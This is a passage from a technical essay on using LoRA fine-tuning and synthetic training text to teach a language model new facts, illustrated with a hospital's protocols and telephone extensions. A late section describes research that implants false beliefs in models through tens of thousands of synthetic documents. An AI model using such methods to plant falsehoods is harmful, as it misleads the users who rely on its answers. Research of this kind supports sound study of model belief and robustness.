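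A similar problem may affect the 2024 results. Biderman and colleagues report searching for good learning rates, but the settings they list for the plain code use the same rate, 0.00001, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In their tests on questions and answers, LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. Too low a rate makes a model learn less and forget less, which is the pattern they found for LoRA. A low rate can't fully explain the results, though, because on the mathematics pages LoRA had a rate four times higher than full fine-tuning and still fell far behind.

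*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces the finding that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best. The study also tests lower rates, using the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for pretraining. In every setting, at least one fully fine-tuned model learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning may therefore protect old knowledge as effectively as switching to an adapter.

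The best learning rate depends only weakly on the rank, *r*. Thinking Machines found that it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The product *BA* is a sum of *r* matrices, each made from one column of *B* and the matching row of *A*. At the first training step, the expected change to each matrix is the same, and the adapter divides the sum by *r*, so the expected change to the model is the same at any rank.

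This holds only if α stays fixed, and in their experiments it was always 32. Biderman and colleagues instead set α to twice the rank, and at rank 256 this beat lower values at every learning rate they tried. They used a different optimiser, which may be why the two groups disagree. Either convention can work, but *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) warns that changing the rank, the scaling or the starting values can make a good learning rate a poor one. Copying a rank from one guide and a learning rate from another may therefore give bad results, even if both values are sensible.

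LoRA has many variants, such as DoRA and PiSSA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) finds that their peak performance is about the same as standard LoRA's once each has a suitable learning rate. Trying different learning rates is therefore probably a better use of time than trying variants.

### Data size

Thinking Machines suggest using a model's total loss on its first pass through a dataset to estimate whether the dataset will fit in an adapter. This loss is an upper limit on the information there is to memorise, and is usually about one bit (the information in one yes-or-no choice) per token.

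By this measure, 20 billion tokens of code contain up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights. If each weight can store 2 bits, an estimate explained below, the adapter holds about 1.3 billion bits, which is far too few for the code. The code questions contain at most 73 million bits and fit easily.

At rank 16, the adapter would hold about 80 million bits, so the code questions only just fit, and its low score isn't surprising. But rank 64 had four times the capacity and also fell short, so capacity doesn't explain everything. The difference between the two groups' tests may explain some of the rest, since one wrong token can make a program fail on HumanEval but barely changes an average loss.

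The hospital's original documents contain at most about 500,000 bits by the same rule, and all ten rewrites together contain at most 5 million. Even a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, with 2.6 million weights, should be able to store every word.

### Two bits per weight

The 2-bit estimate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people and trained small models on them from scratch. Because they drew the details at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A value drawn evenly from *D* possibilities takes log₂ *D* bits. A birth date, one of 67,200 in their data, takes about 16 bits, and a university, one of 300, takes about 8. The city where a person works adds none, because the employer determines it.

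Models of many shapes and sizes stored at least about 2 bits of information per weight, as calculated from their accuracy. They could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

The same calculation works for a telephone list. A ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so it takes 33.2 bits. A list of 10,000 numbers takes 332,000 bits, which would fit in 166,000 weights. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 158,000 such numbers. If the hospital has 2,000 four-digit extensions, at 13.3 bits each, the whole list needs about 13,300 weights, or 0.5% of that adapter.

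Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even with 100 exposures to each useful fact. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two.

Compression can also reduce how much knowledge the weights hold. Storing each trained weight in 8 bits caused no loss, but storing it in 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. QLoRA avoids this problem by keeping its adapter in 16 bits. A hospital that merges its adapter and then compresses the result to 4 bits should test the facts again.

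### Measuring an adapter directly

Allen-Zhu and Li trained whole models, and an adapter might be less efficient because it has to work through frozen weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this with sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by storing it.

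They trained adapters on a tiny frozen model of 2.2 million weights, which let them continue for 256,000 steps.

| Method | Trained weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
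| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Trained prompt | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Full fine-tuning stored close to the 3.6 bits per weight that *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reported for models trained from scratch on random data. LoRA stored somewhat less per weight, but at least 2 bits. Rank-1 adapters on two ordinary Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight and were still improving when training stopped. So an adapter can store about as much as the 2-bit estimate predicts even though its base model is frozen, at least when training is long.

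### Phone numbers in practice

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on a task much closer to the hospital's. Their main test of storage, PhoneBook, pairs invented people with ten-digit phone numbers. They asked the model questions such as "What is the phone number of Jane Doe?" and counted an answer only if every character was right. They also used CounterFact, a set of statements that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is in Italy", and measured how often the change took effect. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of these facts.

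Performance improved with rank on both tests. At any given rank, it stayed steady until the list reached a certain length and then dropped sharply. The drop came at shorter lengths for lower ranks.

The lists were tiny compared with the adapters' theoretical capacity. An entry takes roughly 30 tokens, so 20,000 tokens hold about 700 phone numbers, or 23,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 5.2 million weights and should hold over 400 times as much. Even if a rank-4 adapter had learned the longest list perfectly, it would have stored only about 0.002 bits per weight.

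Short training is one likely reason for the drop. Each adapter was trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 examples, regardless of the list's length. If each example was one entry, each number in a list of 35 would have appeared about 340 times, compared with only 17 times for a list of 700. Some of the drop that looks like the adapter running out of capacity may therefore come from too few repetitions of each number.

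Results from Tan and colleagues give an idea of how often a number must be repeated for an adapter to learn it. They hid random codes in the training data of a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. After 12 exposures, the model had stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a typical two-digit code. For an eight-digit identifier, which contains 26.4 bits, it stored 18.9 bits after 12 exposures and 23.8 after 48. With 2.6 bits still missing, the model has only about a one in six chance of producing the whole identifier.

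The hospital's plan of ten rewrites and four passes gives each fact 40 exposures. That may not be enough for a telephone extension, so it makes sense to repeat the contact list more often than the protocols. At 30 tokens an entry, 100 more passes through 2,000 extensions would add 6 million tokens and cost about $3 at Together AI's LoRA rate.

Training an adapter on more facts than it can hold may also stop it from storing facts that would otherwise fit. When Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on 3,200 random sequences, it stored 54% of the information. With 6,400 sequences, it stored nothing measurable in the same number of steps. A pretrained model starts with strong predictions about text, which training has to override for each random sequence before the adapter can store anything. The training on 6,400 sequences was spread too thinly to reach that point.

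### Why almost learning a number isn't enough

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked at how training falls short of exact recall. They found that the reduction in loss follows a simple formula:

reduction in loss = *C* · *r*ᵃ · ℓ⁻ᵇ + *c*

Here *r* is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and *C*, *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the model and data. The formula matched the measurements closely, but it didn't predict whether the model could reproduce the text, as some models with an average loss near zero got almost nothing right.

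A low average loss can hide one weak token. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 for each of the first nine digits of a phone number, but for the tenth gives the correct digit 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. The average loss is only about 0.1, but a program that always takes the most probable token will get the number wrong every time. If the correct token has a probability above 0.5, such a program will always choose it, because no other token can be more probable. In longer texts, an early mistake also changes the context for everything that follows.

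Xu and colleagues therefore changed the training to focus on tokens whose probability was still below 0.5. The table shows the percentage of phone numbers that each model reproduced exactly.

| Model and training | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.5 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, focused on weak tokens | 1.8 | 34.0 | 70.7 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
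| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 2.3 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

At rank 32, the change doubled Llama's score without adding any weights, so the adapter evidently had capacity that ordinary training hadn't used. The two models also differ a great deal under ordinary training, so a rank that works for one model may be far too low for another of the same size.

Reinforcement learning would not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on their hidden codes with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but it learned none of them because it almost never guessed a code correctly. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, but this is little evidence of the rank that new facts require.

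### Are small adapters more efficient?

Back and colleagues found that low-rank adapters stored the most per weight, peaking at around rank 4. They measured this by taking the length of the longest list an adapter could recall to a set standard and dividing it by the adapter's number of weights. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that storage per weight rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 bits at rank 16.

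The difference probably comes from how each group tested. No list in the PhoneBook test was longer than 20,000 tokens, and once an adapter can recall a whole list, raising its rank can only make it look less efficient. Rank 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B means training 2.7 billion weights to store at most 700 phone numbers. Tan's group trained every adapter on more than it could store, and for much longer, so their figures are better evidence of capacity, while Back's better show what a short, ordinary training run achieves.

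If small adapters are efficient, a user might split the facts among several of them. Back and colleagues divided 64,000 tokens of phone numbers among eight rank-4 adapters, which together had as many weights as one rank-32 adapter. The eight did better as long as the right one was always switched on. In a test with research papers, a search program chose which paper's adapter to use for each question. Results dropped substantially and could fall below those of a single adapter trained on everything. For a hospital with one modest set of documents, a single adapter with a higher rank is simpler and probably safer.

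### Feed-forward or attention layers

Applying LoRA only to attention layers, as Hu and colleagues originally did and many later users have done, now looks like a mistake for learning new material. Thinking Machines compared two Llama-3.1-8B adapters with almost the same number of weights, one of rank 256 on the attention layers and one of rank 128 on the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward adapter did clearly better, and adding attention layers to it did not improve it further. Biderman and colleagues similarly found that the feed-forward layers produced most of LoRA's gains on code.

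Adapters on feed-forward layers also recalled more phone numbers and changed facts than adapters on attention layers in every setting that Back and colleagues tried. This fits earlier evidence that models store facts mostly in feed-forward layers. But Tan and colleagues found the same advantage with random tokens, which have no meaning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per weight, compared with 0.53 for an attention adapter of similar size. They suggest this is because a feed-forward adapter directly changes the numbers the model uses to make its prediction, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

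Depth also seems to matter. Adapters on the first 16 of Llama's 32 layers generally stored more than adapters on the last 16, and on CounterFact they occasionally beat an adapter on all 32. However, some low-rank adapters on only part of the model failed to train reliably on PhoneBook, and Back and colleagues used all layers for their main experiments. The hospital should also use all layers. At rank 16, leaving out the attention layers would remove only about a third of the adapter's 42 million weights.

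### A starting point for the hospital

Rank 64 on every matrix is a reasonable first choice. The adapter then has 168 million weights, needs only about 2 GB more memory than at rank 16, and takes about 70% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. The bit count suggests that far lower ranks would be enough, but the phone-number experiments show that ordinary training often fails to use the capacity they provide. If the adapter learns the facts at rank 64, the hospital can try rank 16 and see whether anything is lost.

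A sensible starting point for an adapter's learning rate is ten times a good rate for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate at which training stays stable, but they chose it only for how well the model learns. In the experiments described earlier, higher rates also led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. For a model that must keep its general medical knowledge, the lowest rate at which it still learns the new facts is probably better.

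If the model still misses facts, raising the rank further may not help. The hospital should first check whether it repeated those facts often enough in training and whether the text presents them in a useful form.

### Raw text and rewritten text

Back and colleagues used the introductions of 15 recent research papers to test how the form of the training text affects learning. They trained rank-16 adapters on the original text, or on questions and answers, summaries and rewrites that GPT-4.1 produced from it. They asked 450 questions about the papers, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 10.

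| Training text | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 questions and answers | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Original and questions | 1,841 | 6.30 | 5.37 |
| 8 summaries and questions | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| 4 rewrites and questions | 3,004 | 6.65 | 5.43 |
| All of these | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Llama's score more than doubled with the full mixture, although every adapter had the same rank and 1,000 training steps. Most of the gain came from the questions and answers. Training on them is an advantage in this test because it also consists of questions, but it would also be an advantage for a hospital assistant, which has to answer questions too. Qwen gained less, and adding the original text to its training questions made almost no difference.

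Questions written by GPT-4.1 gave better results than questions written by Llama-3.1-8B, so using a cheaper model to prepare the text can reduce accuracy. A larger base model helped less consistently. Among Qwen3 models, scores rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and again between 8 and 14 billion, but hardly at all in between.

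## Writing the training material and testing what was learned

A model can learn a sentence word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. After training on the hospital's contact list, it might complete "Heron Ward's telephone extension is" with 4417, then give a wrong number to a nurse who asks how to ring Heron. This is probably part of why Back and colleagues' adapters learned so much more from questions and summaries than from the original papers. A test that only repeats the training sentence won't detect this failure.

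### Facts in a single wording

Allen-Zhu and Li isolated this problem in 2023 using 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, in a fixed order. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and tested it on the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

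The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with over five times as many weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. LoRA and full fine-tuning both failed at the question stage, so the problem was how the model had stored the facts.

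The researchers then started again with more varied biographies:

| Biographies in training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why variety helped, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a person's attributes at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a probe identified the employer almost 100% of the time just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently tied "Meta Platforms" to all the text before it, including a birthday in October 1996 and a degree from MIT. A question that gives only the name "Anya Briar Forger" lacks those cues. After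 training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could identify almost every attribute right after the person's name.

Mixing questions into the training from the start also helped. When the researchers trained a model on one biography per person, together with questions about half the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Four-fifths of the training entries were questions. This result gives the hospital a reason to train on documents and questions together instead of one after the other.

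These small models were trained only on biographies, whereas Llama 3.1 has already been trained on most kinds of question, so a single wording may work better there. But the weakness remains. Jang and colleagues' model, described earlier, could complete a sentence about an invented capital but not a list entry. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) found that pretrained models struggle to learn new facts from plain documents and that training on many variations of each fact could help. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biographies, also treats varied text as crucial for anything beyond memorisation.

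### The reversal curse

Rewording is of limited use if every version states the fact in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each with 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

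| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the model was no more likely to answer "Daphne Barrington" than a random name from the training set. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders didn't help, and neither did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

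The likely cause is that models train by predicting later text from earlier text. From the sentence about Barrington, a model learns to predict the film from the name, because the film comes later, but it never has to predict the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

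Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Calderon and colleagues' test of GPT-5, mentioned earlier, found a gap of only nine points, though on different questions. Facts in Wikipedia usually appear elsewhere too, often in the reverse order. But the hospital's extensions appear in only one list, so a model trained on "Heron Ward: 4417" may well be unable to tell a switchboard operator whose number 4417 is.

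### Writing out the inferences before training

A model that can't reverse a fact stored in its weights can usually do so when the fact is in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used this ability to improve the training text. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, mostly on nonsense facts that no model could have learned before, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They either fine-tuned the model on the facts or put them in its prompt, then measured which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

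On the celebrity data, the fine-tuned model got almost none of the reversals right, while the model with the whole dataset in its prompt got nearly all of them. Putting the data in the prompt also worked much better on syllogisms, which require combining two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

The researchers then asked a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked for conclusions that linked one document to the others. When they added this text to the training data, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better on several other tests. The added text only stated what the original sentences already implied, but training on those sentences alone had not taught the model these implications.

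Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial exception to the reversal curse, using a more connected body of knowledge that described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. After ordinary fine-tuning on these articles, the model did somewhat better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other statements pointed to the same conclusion. The reversal curse may therefore affect the hospital's protocols, which refer to one another, less than its telephone list. But when the training text gave only a category's parent category, the model remained poor at working out other facts about that category under every method.

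*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) describes a method called prompt distillation. A model answers questions with the text in its prompt, and is then trained to give the same answers without the text. In the study, this worked clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers.

### EntiGraph

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to 265 real articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens in total. Its method, EntiGraph, first asks GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and concepts in a document. GPT-4 Turbo then gets the document again with two or three of these entities and writes a passage about how they are related. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a short source can produce many different passages.

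The resulting text had 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the originals. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, mixed with ordinary pretraining text. They then tested it, without access to the documents, on 4,609 four-option questions about them, where guessing would score 25%. Training raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, above the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without the documents.

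Training on the original documents made the model worse. Training on repeatedly rephrased versions of them helped, but accuracy rose so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the amount of text raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

They explain this growth with a simple mathematical model, in which a fact is a link between two entities and training memorises only the links that the text states. Suppose one document says that Maura Flint manages Heron Ward and another gives the ward's extension. The two facts together link Flint to 4417, but no sentence says so until a synthetic passage spells it out. After *t* synthetic passages, the share of all possible links that the model has learned is roughly

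accuracy = *p* + *C* × (1 − Σ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

*p* is the share that the source states directly, and *C* sets how much deduction can add. μ(*k*) is the share of links of type *k*, and *a*ₖ is the chance that the next passage supplies a given link of that type. If that chance were 1% for every link, 100 passages would supply about 63% of the deducible links and 300 would supply 95%. Because the chances vary, easy links are supplied early and difficult ones much later, so accuracy rises for a long time at a slowing rate. The formula fitted the measured accuracy closely.

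Accuracy in this model cannot exceed *p* + *C*. Producing more synthetic text can't teach a fact that the hospital's documents neither state nor imply. If the text seems to teach one, that fact either came from the writing model's earlier training or was made up.

At EntiGraph's ratio, the hospital's 500,000 tokens would become 175 million. Training on that text twice would cost about $170 at Together AI's LoRA rate, compared with about $10 for the earlier, smaller plan. Generating the text with GPT OSS 120B would cost at least $130, and more if the model has to reread a long document for every passage. The hospital could afford this, but no one on its staff could read all the text.

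### Active Reading

EntiGraph gives the writing model one fixed task, whereas in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes several ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, making up analogies or quizzing itself. A separate prompt then applies each strategy to the document. In one version, the researchers also described the coming test, so the model could first generate likely questions and then propose strategies to suit them.

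One study compared ways of generating training text by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each, mixed with 10% ordinary pretraining text. It tested the models on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and on the FinanceBench questions that ask for information from company filings.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, information questions |
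|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| No training, document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better than the other methods because its training text was more varied. Paraphrases and generated questions about the same document repeated one another's phrases far more than Active Reading's texts did. This explanation fits the biography experiment, but they didn't test the effect of variety on its own. Missing answers don't explain the difference, because in a sample of 100 questions, generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the test answers than Active Reading did.

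Llama's pretraining data probably included the SimpleWikiQA facts, so Active Reading may have made some of them easier to recall instead of adding new ones. The 4 billion words were written about only some 6,000 source articles, or about 0.1% of Wikipedia, which works out to hundreds of thousands of words per article.

Larger collections are harder to learn. When the researchers added 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, accuracy on SimpleWikiQA fell substantially. The wrong answers were often close to correct. For example, when asked who received a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and using a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text recovered the lost accuracy. With these changes, the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion generated tokens about all of Wikipedia. It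 scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%.

It is unclear how capable the writing model needs to be. Lin and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model learned slightly more from its own text than from text written by a 70-billion-weight model (66.3% against 62.3%). Back and colleagues' adapters did better when a stronger model wrote the training text, perhaps because the quality of each sentence matters more when there are only a few thousand tokens per document.

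### Counting facts instead of tokens

A language model that writes training questions without being told which facts to cover will miss some of them. Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this with six Wikipedia articles about sporting events, five of them too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. They trained GPT-4 with rank-16 LoRA on questions and answers that they generated in two ways.

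In the token-based method, GPT-4 wrote questions about each section until their total length was ten times that of the section. About 20% of the facts in the articles still had no question, while one fact had more than 25. These counts are approximate because the researchers matched questions to facts by the similarity of their embeddings. In the fact-based method, GPT-4 first split the article into short single facts, using full names instead of pronouns, then wrote ten questions about each fact.

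Models trained on fact-based questions improved steadily as the number of questions per fact rose from one to five to ten. Models trained on token-based questions scored well on a test generated the same way, but at the middle size they scored 13–37% lower, in relative terms, on a test that covered every fact. So an organisation that generates its training and test questions with the same prompt may never discover which facts are missing from both.

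Fact-based training has a drawback, since it used about twice as many tokens at each size. To check whether more questions helped only by making training longer, the researchers compared ten questions per fact for three passes with five questions per fact for six passes. Ten questions did better on all six articles, though sometimes by only 3–5%.

### Turning one fact into a training set

These studies suggest the following procedure:

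1. Break each document into single facts and write them as short sentences with full names.
2. Write every fact in several wordings and in both directions, as statements and as questions.
3. Put related documents into a model's prompt together and ask it to write out what follows from them.
4. Ask for longer texts of different kinds that use the facts in varying order.
5. Compare the generated text with the source and delete anything the source doesn't support.
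6. Mix the statements, questions and longer texts with some ordinary text and train on them together.

A simple program can flag any number in the generated text that doesn't appear in the source. A second model can check the rest against the source, and a person can read a sample and everything that involves a dose.

For the telephone extension, the training set might include these items:

| Kind of text | Example |
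|---|---|
| Original fact | Heron Ward's telephone extension is 4417. |
| New wording | To reach the nurses on Heron Ward, dial 4417. |
| Reversed | Extension 4417 rings on Heron Ward. |
| Question and answer | Which extension reaches Heron Ward? 4417. |
| Reversed question and answer | Which ward has extension 4417? Heron Ward. |
| Combined with another fact | Heron Ward is the stroke unit, so dial 4417 for the stroke unit. |
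| Contrast with a similar fact | Heron Ward is on 4417, but Kestrel Ward is on 4471. |
| Part of a longer text | Before moving a patient to Heron Ward, new porters should ring 4417 and ask for the nurse in charge. |

The contrast is meant to prevent errors like the one about Geoffrey Hinton, in which a model correctly answers a related question instead of the one it was asked. None of these studies tested contrasts separately, so their benefit is a guess.

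Training for four passes on eight items like these gives the model 32 exposures to the number. Tan and colleagues' results suggested that an identifier may need more, so the hospital should write extra versions before adding passes.

### A test plan for new facts

The hospital should write its test questions before training, and only the first kind below may appear in the training text. Asking the model the questions before training as well as after gives a baseline.

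| Test | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | Which extension reaches Heron Ward? | 4417 |
| Reworded | I need to speak to someone on Heron. What do I dial? | 4417 |
| Reverse | I have a missed call from 4417. Who was it? | Heron Ward |
| Two-step | What is the extension of the ward that Maura Flint manages? | 4417 |
| Fact should not matter | What do herons eat? | Mostly fish, with no mention of the ward |

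If the model fails a question worded as in training, it hasn't memorised the fact, and the hospital should check the number of exposures, the learning rate and the rank. If it passes that question but fails the reworded one, the training text probably needs more variety. Failing the reverse question usually means the text gave the fact in only one direction.

For the two-step question, the training text has to state each fact but never both together, because otherwise the model can answer from a single memorised sentence. The two-step question is likely to be the hardest of the five tests. Zhao and colleagues found that models were generally poor at using fine-tuned facts in multi-step reasoning, even facts they could state when asked directly.

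The last test should also include questions similar to the trained one, such as a question about the extension of a Heron Ward at a different hospital. The correct response to these is "I don't know."

A test of 200 facts is large enough to find serious problems. If the model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

### Question-and-answer training through commercial services

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) ran several of these tests on five models that OpenAI and Google then let customers fine-tune. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of failures is still useful. The study trained each model on plain question-and-answer pairs for up to 30 passes, using the services' default settings, and reported the best result.

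The new facts came from September 2024 news stories and from descriptions of invented people. The updated facts were changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library. Across all five models, accuracy on changed versions of the questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
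|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, same question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| News, year changed | 4% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Invented people, same question | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical guidelines, patient case | 54% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| Renamed functions, writing code | 18% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

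The two Gemini models failed to memorise even the training questions about new facts, which lowers the averages considerably. The three OpenAI models alone average about 60% for new facts and 25% for updated ones. GPT-4o mini nearly passed the reworded tests after seeing each fact in one form, so training on a single wording doesn't always fail in a pretrained model. The much larger GPT-4o did surprisingly badly, possibly because the default settings suited it less.

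All the models failed on questions where the learned fact should not have affected the answer. One had learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. When the researchers changed the year in the question to 2030, it still answered 103. The models also failed to combine facts. After learning how much two invented people weighed, none was reliably better than before training at identifying the heavier person.

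The medical results are the most relevant to a hospital. One model correctly learned that the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 in adults without other conditions. But when given a healthy 72-year-old patient, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. The model would have passed a test that asked only for the age limit. Updated facts are probably harder to learn than new ones because the old version remains in the weights, linked to many situations that the new question-and-answer pair doesn't mention. The training text for a changed protocol should therefore include patient cases on both sides of the change.

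### Whether new facts hold up under challenge

A model that gives the right answer may withdraw it when a user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with false facts in *Believe It or Not*. They say a model "believes" a fact to the extent that it uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

The researchers generated 40,000 documents for each of 24 false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each document took the fact for granted. A model first planned document types, such as news articles and textbooks, then planned, wrote and revised the individual documents. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring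 up the fact in unrelated conversations, the failure that the question about herons tests for.

The trained models used most of the facts in related tasks as well as in answers to direct questions. For example, the cake model put the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven. The trained models also generally kept their answers through a four-turn debate with another model, and when a prompt told them that their training had included something false. Models that had the false fact only in their prompt also used it in related tasks, but often dropped it when challenged. Training on varied documents again worked better than training on paraphrases of one description.

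Training was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same firmness without training a new model for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact in a tag in the prompt, so that the model would treat any tagged fact as its own knowledge. With new facts, it came close to individually trained models on some tests of reasoning, but it abandoned the facts more often when a user claimed that authoritative sources disagreed. Training a model on a single fact, however, weakened its ability to tell real names from invented ones.

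The hospital's facts are mostly easy cases by this standard, since nothing in a model's earlier training contradicts a telephone extension. Holding firmly to a learned fact is useful when a user is mistaken, but it becomes dangerous if the training text was wrong. A model that learned a wrong dose from thousands of varied documents may keep giving that dose even after a doctor corrects it, so the checking step becomes more important as the amount of synthetic text grows.

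### Why some studies succeed and others fail

Studies of fine-tuning on new facts report anything from near-total failure to accuracy as good as having the document at hand. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the training text and the test questions. Lin and colleagues kept the model, the source documents and the amount of training fixed, and accuracy ranged from 16% with repeated documents to 66% with Active Reading. When Wu and colleagues reworded the questions they put to the same trained GPT-4o, its score on the invented people fell from 91% to 19%.

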